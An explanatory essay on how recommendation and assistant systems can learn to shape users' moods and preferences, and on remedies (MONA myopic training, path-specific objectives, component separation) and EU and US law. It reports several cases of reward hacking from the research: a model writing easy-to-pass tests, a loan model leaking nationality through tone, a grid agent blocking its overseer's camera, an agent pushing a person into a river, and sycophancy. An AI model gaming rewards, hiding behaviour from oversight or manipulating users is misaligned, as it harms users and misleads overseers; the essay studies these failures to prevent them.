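Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, which must not depend on the action's actual consequences. In the app, clicks would be the immediate reward and an editor could supply the approval. The garden article gets 0.30 in clicks and the storm article 0.25, so the app shows the storm article only if the editor rates it more than 0.05 higher, perhaps because a storm is coming and readers need to prepare.

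Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a learner trained this way has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making an action look better than it is.

The MONA experiments involve tasks rather than users, but two of them resemble the article and the offer, because the first step can make the second score higher. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but easy to pass. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards scored lower during training but did better on a separate set of thorough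 tests.

In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. After ordinary training, the model's rewritten applications still revealed nationality through their tone. One described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's decisions became much less accurate. The model trained with MONA was about as accurate as possible without using nationality, and the swap made little difference to its accuracy.

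The third experiment was a small grid game in which a learner pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. The learner can score twice by blocking the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that the learner cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA training, it never cheated, and it did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time.

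These results depend on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The summaries began to reveal nationality again, because those that led the frozen copy to the right decision earned more approval.

A company could make the same mistake by replacing the editor with a model that predicts how much insurance each article will sell. Suppose the forecast adds 0.20 to the garden article's score and 0.30 to the storm article's, so the totals are again 0.50 and 0.55. The app would then choose the storm article and worry its readers, even though it is still myopic.

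Heath tested using simple models that had learned to tell the intended behaviour from cheating as the source of approval. In the best run the learner never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and a learner that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath suggests testing the method on content recommendation in future, and expects the main difficulty to be finding an approval signal that reflects what is good for users rather than what engages them.

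MONA does nothing about influence that increases reward within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. The designer decides what counts as a step. If a company treats a whole conversation as one step and rates it at the end, an opening compliment gets credit for the rating. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Even with small steps, a chatbot might prepare a customer for an offer without being rewarded for it, for example because it imitates salespeople in its training text.

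MONA is most limiting for systems meant to do people lasting good. An overseer can reward a fitness app for a reminder she expects to help, but not for a benefit nobody foresaw. Google needed months of data to measure how much poor ads lead people to ignore later ones, and a reviewer judging one page at a time could not have supplied that figure. Under MONA, researchers have to discover such effects in separate studies, which overseers can then take into account.

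Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a mistake. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most of those systems' cheating.

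### Leaving one route out of the score

A more selective remedy keeps the long horizon but gives an action no credit for what it achieves by changing the person's state. Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, three years before *MONA*.

The method is for delicate states, which are both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm by deliberate influence). Political beliefs are an example. They are subtle because there may be no ethical ranking of them to write down, and because people may not trust the designer to write one. For the method to work, the state must also be stable, so that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

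Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, Z the delicate state and π the policy that the system will follow afterwards. The learner maximises the expected value of

U_{π, a, Z_ā}

This is the total reward if the system takes action a but the delicate state develops as it would have after ā. For the app, with γ = 1 and the garden article as the default, the calculation is:

| | Garden article | Storm article |
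|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sales, with the mood each article produces | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary score | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Sales, with the mood the garden article produces | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Path-specific score | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Both articles now get credit for sales at the calm reader's purchase rate of 4%, so the storm article loses its advantage. If the storm article also sold some insurance by telling readers what repairs cost, it would keep the credit for those sales. Setting γ = 0 would remove that credit. Unlike a penalty for changing people's preferences, the method does not discourage articles just because they affect readers.

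The default affects what the app chooses. Suppose there is also a guide to home insurance, which earns 0.20 in clicks. It sells insurance to 5% of readers who are as calm as the garden article would leave them, and to 9% of those who are as worried as the storm article would leave them. The garden article sells insurance to 4% of the calm readers and 6% of the worried ones.

| Default | Score of garden article | Score of insurance guide |
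|---|---|---|
| Garden article | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 |
| Storm article | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 |

If the storm article is the default, the app shows the insurance guide, which suits worried readers, even if its actual readers are calm. A company that used its present app as the default would therefore build the effects of any existing shaping into the new app.

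Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fill in the default state. The most principled is to simulate how the state would develop under a policy the designers trust. Designers who can't do that can assume a rule for how the state usually changes, or freeze it at its starting value. Freezing a reader's mood may be reasonable for a ten-minute session, but freezing her interests for a year would ignore everything she learned in that time.

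Over more than one step, the company can't measure the path-specific score by experiment, however many readers take part. If a reader follows a link in the storm article, the score should include the later reading this leads to, but not the extra worry. The calculation therefore has to treat her as having followed the link when it adds up her later clicks, but as being without the link when it works out her mood. A simulator can run one imaginary reader both ways, but with real readers the company has to rely on assumptions and measure their moods at least partly. Mistakes in these estimates make the app choose worse articles, but they don't bring back the incentive to worry people, provided the mood in the calculation does not depend on the article chosen.

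In the first of two experiments, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific score takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. Farquhar and colleagues then made the agents act at random 10% of the time. When the path-specific agent pushed the person in by accident, it then took the short way.

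A path-specific score removes the incentive for state shaping but not for targeting. An app trained with one would not make readers worried in order to sell them insurance, but it could still take advantage of readers who arrived worried. A company that also objects to that needs a separate rule.

The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty because, in their view, a site may try to win loyalty by giving good service. They left the recommenders' own training as it was and changed the score that decided which ones to copy. Across 100 runs, all three ways of filling in the default slowed the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

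Users' interests still changed a good deal. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics. The simulation is not stable in the sense the method requires. Real feeds may not be stable either if the articles that best suit people's present views also happen to push them towards more extreme views, and removing the incentive would not stop that shift.

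### Eight ways to score a changing person

A path-specific score doesn't reward a system for changing a chosen part of the person's state. That suits an insurance seller but not a therapist, whose work is to change how people think and feel. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines whether a better objective could allow good influence and rule out the rest. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse her later requests for junk food. If the assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice could then end up satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

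The paper compares eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop in better ways |
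| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, one step ahead | Still allows clickbait and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one set of preferences the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the right set |
| Unambiguous improvement | That of every set of preferences the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

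Myopic training uses the sixth of these objectives, and the paper lists path-specific objectives as similar to natural shifts. The natural shifts objective judges the assistant by the preferences a person would have developed alone, but it can still lead to influence the person regrets. For example, Derek longs to be a poet and would still long to be one if the assistant left him alone. The objective would therefore reward the assistant for pushing him into a life he turns out to dislike.

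The last objective is the paper's own attempt to avoid choosing between versions of a person. It accepts a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where θ is a set of preferences, EU_θ is the expected total reward judged by those preferences and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other improves on for some versions of the person without making it worse for others. All seven other objectives can select a policy that at least one version of the person considers worse than having no system at all.

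Each of the eight objectives is either too permissive or too cautious, so designers have to accept a system that does very little or decide for themselves which influence is legitimate. The examples are tiny and were built to make the objectives fail, so they prove that the failures are possible but not that they are common. However, the objectives fail even though the designer in these examples knows exactly what people prefer and how their preferences change, so better data alone would not solve the problem. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define. For the app, it could mean showing a blank page, articles in order of publication or a human editor's choice.

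The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve. An insurance company also has an easier choice than a therapy provider, because it can do its job without changing anyone's mood.

### Keeping sales figures away from the content

A company can divide the app into two components. One chooses articles and learns only from clicks on them, while the other chooses offers and learns from sales. The offer component may respond to the reader's mood, but it can't choose the article that produces that mood. In the causal diagram, no arrow runs from the purchase to the article component's reward, so that component has no incentive to affect purchases.

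OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers would remove the incentive if it also applies to training. Microsoft's ad system for Copilot already resembles the offer component.

Separation is easier to check than a path-specific score because an auditor can see which data each component receives without measuring anyone's mood. In the original example, separation costs the company 0.05 per reader, or about 9% of what the app would earn by showing the storm article. It is also less precise, because the article component gets no credit even for sales that come from useful information.

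The separation covers only the sales signal. The recommender that polarized its simulated users learned from clicks alone, so an article component with a long horizon could still change readers to get more clicks later. Sales can also affect the component's data indirectly. If its training counts time spent in the app, that will include time spent reading about insurance policies. If advertisers pay more to appear beside storm articles, a score based on each page's advertising income will reward storm articles too.

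An outer loop can undo the separation even if nothing leaks. Take the two versions from the earlier example, one with 10% storm articles and the other with 30%, and suppose that both learn only from clicks:

| Storm articles | Clicks | Sales | Total income | Total with sales fixed at the calm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.295 | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 30% | 0.285 | 0.23 | 0.515 | 0.485 |

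A company that chooses by total income still keeps the second version, although neither version learned from sales. The same could happen to an app trained with MONA or a path-specific score, because those methods don't control how managers choose between finished versions.

The last column applies the path-specific correction to the company's own choice, much as Farquhar and colleagues did in the news simulation. Since sales are the same in both rows, the company can get the same ranking by comparing clicks alone. But it would miss ordinary faults, such as a version so slow that readers leave before they see the offer. One compromise is to use sales only to reject versions that sell far less than the current one. This still favours worrying articles a little, but a version can't be chosen for selling more.

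### Laws about purpose and effect

Companies have little reason to give up income voluntarily, so they may adopt these methods only if rules require it. The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

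The word "effect" could extend the ban to influence that nobody planned, while "purposefully" seems to exclude it. In guidelines published the same month, the European Commission favours the broader reading. It accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, for instance when such techniques earn better human feedback, and that the ban may still apply.

The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. A chatbot that persuades transplant patients to skip their medicine could well meet it, but an app that shows true articles about storms and then sells fairly priced insurance almost certainly would not. According to the Act's preamble, lawful advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves.

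The proposed Digital Fairness Act sets a lower threshold. The Commission published it on 11 November 2026, and Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The prohibition would depend on the interface's likely effects, not the trader's intent. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

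Existing EU law judges commercial practices by their influence on "transactional decisions". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposed act treats continuing to use a service as such a decision. This matters for feeds and companion apps, which may profit from keeping people engaged without selling them anything at that moment. The proposal would also ban ten deceptive designs outright, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. That ban might cover a companion chatbot that keeps pleading after a user says goodbye, but it might not cover a single intriguing remark.

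The proposal is milder on features that encourage compulsive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 lists autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive use. But in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that it mostly requires companies to let users turn such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly because this would disrupt business models. Among people who supported EU action in its consultation, 58% preferred to opt in.

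An off switch is also poorly suited to stopping state shaping. A reader can see autoplay and turn it off, but she can't see that the app chose an article for the mood it would leave her in. A useful switch would have to change how the system chooses, for instance by having a component that never learns from sales pick her articles.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising protects only minors and sensitive categories of data. The general test of vulnerability covers a person's circumstances only if they are grave enough to impair her judgement, so worry left over from reading an article would probably not qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability online often comes from temporary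 conditions such as exhaustion or loneliness, which companies can infer from behaviour.

In the United States, Senator Markey asked questions about ads in ChatGPT, but his letter imposed no duties. The Federal Trade Commission can use general consumer law against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company meant to mislead anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This is again a test of effects, and showing someone a true article and then a fair offer would rarely fail it.

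A ban that depended on what a company's staff intended would miss most state shaping, because the optimizer can find the strategy without anyone asking for it. A ban based on effects can cover state shaping, but it also covers influence that is only a by-product. An app that chose storm articles for their photographs could worry as many readers and sell as much insurance as one that chose them because they worry readers. The two apps are equally bad for readers, which is a good argument for judging both by their effects. But almost any news changes someone's mood, so such a law needs a threshold for how much influence is too much. The phrase "materially distort" leaves that threshold to regulators and courts.

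A ban based on effects is also easier to enforce than one based on purpose, because an authority could measure effects by requiring a randomized holdout. To prove purpose, it would need the training rewards, the metrics behind each release and probably a retrained copy of the app.
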